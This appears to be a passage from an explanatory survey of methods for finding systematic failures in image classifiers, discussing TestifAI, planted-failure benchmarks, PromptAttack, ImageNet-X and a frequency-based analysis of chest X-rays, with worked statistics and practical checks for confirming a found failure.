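The size of the untested region doesn't determine how much the tester would learn by testing it. If each feature changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, ten sweeps determine the output everywhere in the cube. Volume also counts every combination equally, though the thickest fog may never occur with the brightest sun. The value of further testing depends on how strongly the features interact in conditions the classifier will meet.

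*TestifAI* measures how often failures occur under combinations of three or four changes, such as brightness, zoom and blur. Each change has five levels, plus a level of zero that leaves the picture unchanged. Three changes therefore give 216 combinations, of which 16 use at most one change, 75 use two and 125 use all three. Each test applies one combination to every picture in a collection and records the classifier's accuracy.

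If changes acted independently, their combined accuracy would be the product of their separate accuracies. For example, three changes that give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on their own would together give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Because this multiplication often fails, the program trains a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the 91 tests with at most two changes and uses it to predict the other 125.

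Across four image tasks and one language task, the predictions had an aggregate error of less than 7%, and more than 90% of the errors for single tests were within 10 percentage points. These tests include the 91 used in training, which makes the figure look better. The forest was trained on no tests from the region where all three changes are at level 3 or above, which makes that region harder to predict. The error in average accuracy there reached 10.9 points on the worst task, so the 7% figure does not hold everywhere.

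This is good evidence that pairs of changes contain much of the information about larger combinations. It doesn't justify testing one feature at a time, because the program relies on all 75 pairs. With four changes, it still needs only 171 of the 1,296 combinations. According to the paper, predictions may fail when three or more changes interact in ways that don't appear in any pair. Adding some three-way tests improved the predictions for four changes.

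The results are also average accuracies, which hide glitches in single pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, a glitch in one changes the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Recovering failures that researchers planted

Researchers have built programs to find recurring failures by sorting a classifier's errors into groups of similar pictures. These programs are hard to judge on an ordinary classifier because nobody has a complete list of its systematic failures. Plumb and colleagues therefore planted failures in classifiers and checked which ones the programs found.

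Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to answer whether a picture contained a square. They mislabelled the training pictures that contained chosen combinations of features, such as a square with a circle. The networks were almost always wrong on pictures with those combinations and about 99% accurate on the others. They made 100 such test cases, each with one to three planted failures.

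Each program could return up to ten groups of pictures. A group matched a planted failure if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that failure. The program counted as finding the failure if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of that failure's pictures. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

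| Program | Planted failures found, shapes | Groups matching no planted failure, shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The researchers who compared the programs also built PlaneSpot, but the drop in performance from shapes to photographs is more important. Even with easier thresholds, the best program missed half of the failures in photographs. A search that finds no systematic failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

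The low shares of false groups are less reassuring than they look, because Plumb and colleagues left out cases in which a program found none of the planted failures. They also couldn't calculate these shares for photographs, where a group might match a real failure that nobody had planted. All four programs did worse when a network had more planted failures, partly because they merged several into one group. They also had trouble with failures that depended on position, such as whether the square was above the middle of the picture. A tester could check for that kind of failure directly by varying the square's vertical position.

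Plumb and colleagues tried to plant failures by giving wrong labels to groups of training photographs, such as those of elephants with people. The network learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 cases. Wrong training labels for a group therefore do not necessarily make a network fail on new pictures from that group. It is also unclear whether failures planted this way resemble those that arise by themselves.

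### Rare combinations of attributes

A collection of photographs may contain too few examples of an unusual combination of attributes to reveal a failure, so Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generate the missing pictures in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Their method, PromptAttack, fills in a written description with attributes such as a minivan's colour and surroundings. A text-to-image model then produces many pictures that fit the description, and the classifier labels them.

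The systematic error on a group of pictures generated from one description is the amount by which the classifier's error exceeds the error that no classifier could avoid. This unavoidable error cannot be measured, so it is assumed to be close to zero, and descriptions are chosen whose correct class should be clear. Groups are ranked by their median score to keep a few badly generated pictures from dominating the result, but this doesn't help if most pictures for a description are invalid.

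The number of descriptions grows quickly, and six attributes with five values each already give 15,625 combinations. Metzen and colleagues can limit the search to a set in which every pair of values appears at least once, which in this example takes only 25 well-chosen combinations. But for any three attributes, those 25 cover at most 25 of the 125 possible triples of values, so the search would probably miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values appear together.

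In one example, a VGG16 often labelled one group of minivans "snowplow", a ViT-L/32 labelled another "pickup" and a ResNet50 labelled a third "police van". Each error rate was measured on 400 generated pictures, which puts it within about five percentage points of the rate for all such pictures. Each failure recurred across hundreds of pictures with the same description, which a single adversarial example could not show, but each seems specific to its network.

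An image generator makes it easy to correct for selection. After the search picks the worst description, the tester can generate 400 new pictures from it and measure the failure rate again. The new rate still applies only to generated pictures, which may differ from photographs of the same scene.

### Weaknesses along dimensions chosen in advance

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with existing photographs and a list of properties that safety experts care about. For a pedestrian detector, these might include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels each photograph with these properties, and a program searches for combinations where the detector often fails. Every result therefore has a description that developers can use to collect more examples.

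CLIP makes mistakes, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 40% of partly hidden pedestrians and 5% of the others. If CLIP is right about 70% of those it labels hidden and 90% of those it labels visible, the measured error rates will be 29.5% and 8.5%. The true rate for hidden pedestrians is

(a·q − b·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

where a and b are the measured rates for the two labels and p and q are the shares of those labels that are correct. In the example, this gives (0.295 × 0.9 − 0.085 × 0.3)/0.6 = 0.40, as it should.

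The formula assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether CLIP labelled the person correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. For example, both programs may fail on a pedestrian who is barely visible. The researchers derive extra terms to correct for this, but estimating those terms takes a lot of human labelling, so they also offer a version without them.

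The program picks the worst of many combinations, so selection bias remains even when the properties are chosen in advance. Ten properties with four values each form 720 pairs of values. Suppose each pair has 50 photographs and the detector's true error rate is 10% everywhere. About two pairs would still have a measured error rate of 24% or more by chance. The highest-ranking pairs therefore need to be tested on new photographs, just as much as a glitch found by a solver does.

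### Failures shared across networks

The largest body of evidence on ordinary photographs comes from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022). Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and marked which of 16 factors made it different, including pose, texture, lighting and an object blocking the view. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then examined the errors of 2,200 networks, using only the most important factor for each photograph in most of the analysis.

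A factor's error ratio is the error rate on photographs with that factor divided by the network's overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, blocked views and unusual subcategories, such as an uncommon breed of dog. It therefore misclassified about a third of those photographs, compared with 16% overall.

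Networks with very different designs and training had trouble with the same factors, although in the minivan results each network had its own failure. These findings are compatible because a factor such as texture is much broader than one description of a minivan. Networks may share a general difficulty and still make different mistakes on particular pictures.

Some of the shared difficulty may come from the data set. ImageNet's labels were least accurate for the factors with the most errors. If a photograph shows one breed but is labeled as another, a network's correct answer is counted as an error.

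The transformer handled differences in pose well, although Alcorn and colleagues found that pose caused most of the errors in their rendered scenes. The tests cover different ranges of poses. Annotators marked a different pose or position in about 80% of the photographs, so most of these differences must have been ordinary, unlike many of the random poses in the renders. The rendered failures can be real and still have little effect on accuracy for typical photographs.

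These results show which properties are associated with errors, but not whether those properties cause them. A dark photograph may also have a blocked view or an unusual background, and recording only one factor per photograph hides the others. To find out whether the lighting causes an error, a tester would have to change only the lighting.

### X-rays grouped by their frequency profiles

A shared property may be one that people don't notice. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by their frequency profiles. It used the Fourier transform to split each image into patterns that repeat at different scales. Broad shadows contribute to low frequencies, while sharp edges and noise contribute to high ones. The profile gives the average strength at each frequency across all directions.

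Researchers trained networks on X-rays from one collection to detect three conditions, then tested them on that collection and three others. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

To check whether the profiles mattered, the researchers compared the frequency groups with random groups of the same sizes and shares of sick patients. Over 50 repetitions, AUROC varied more between the frequency groups than between the random ones, sometimes almost twice as much. The result held for three network designs and for every number of groups from two to ten. Some random groups will also perform badly by chance, so this comparison directly addresses the worry about selection.

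Halimi and colleagues' most striking figure has less support. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), AUROC in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health was 0.835 overall but 0.645 in the worst group. Splitting the same X-rays by age, sex or view gave values between 0.824 and 0.863. But 0.645 matches the result for a group that pools all the X-rays with unusual profiles. Those profiles may be unusual in different ways, so the X-rays may not share a property that could explain the errors. The researchers also don't report a random comparison for this group.

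The pattern also varied between hospitals. In a Spanish collection, the networks did better than average on X-rays with unusual profiles for two of the three conditions. In the collection used for training, they did about as well on these X-rays as on the rest, which fits the idea that they had learned to handle profiles they had seen. An unusual profile therefore seems to be a good reason to check a network's answers, but it doesn't reliably indicate an error.

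A sweep could test whether frequency causes the difference. The tester would gradually sharpen or blur an X-ray that the network ranks correctly, to move its frequency profile towards that of a weak group. If the score fell at similar profiles in X-rays from many patients, the network would probably be reacting to the frequencies rather than to something else that those patients have in common.

### Checks on a found case

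A narrow dip in one sweep could be a sign of a failure like these or an artefact of the search. The easiest check is to sweep the neighbouring values in smaller steps and measure the dip's width. Suppose a classifier mislabels a car over a band of angles, and the angles that occur in use are spread evenly over 60 degrees. A band 2 degrees wide would affect one picture in 30, while one 0.01 degrees wide would affect one in 6,000. Some bands in tree models are so narrow that no stored pixel value falls inside them.

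The tester should also vary the features that were held fixed. If the failure persists under small changes in lighting, distance and background, it covers a region of possible images. If any small change removes it, the search has probably found an exact combination of features that cameras will rarely reproduce. Methods that expand an interval of failing feature values can map the region, provided the tester also checks inside it.

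Testing the classifier on new pictures shows whether the failure is specific to the original object or linked to the property. The tester writes down the suspected property, such as "cars seen side-on under a low sun", and collects examples without looking at the classifier's answers. If the failure affects at least 5% of such cars, testing 59 new ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester also needs similar cars under a high sun for comparison, because a 20% error rate under a low sun is little evidence of a specific failure if the classifier gets 20% of all cars wrong. People should check the labels of both sets, since an invalid picture can't confirm a failure.

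Retraining the same design, first from a different random start and then on different pictures from the same source, helps the tester find the cause of a failure. A failure that returns each time probably comes from the data or the design. One that disappears probably depended on the details of a single training run, as most of the sufficient pixel sets in the study by Carter and colleagues seem to have done. Such a failure may still matter to anyone who uses the original network. If the tester suspects missing data, a third run should include new examples of the property, and the tester should measure the result on objects not in those examples.

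Natural photographs are the strictest check, because they avoid faults in the renderer or generator and can show how often the property occurs. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a car side-on under a low sun, a tester would need about 590,000 random photographs to find 59 of them. The tester can stage the scene instead, as Leclerc and colleagues did with their studio objects. Staged photographs can confirm that the classifier fails under those conditions, but they can't show how often the conditions arise.
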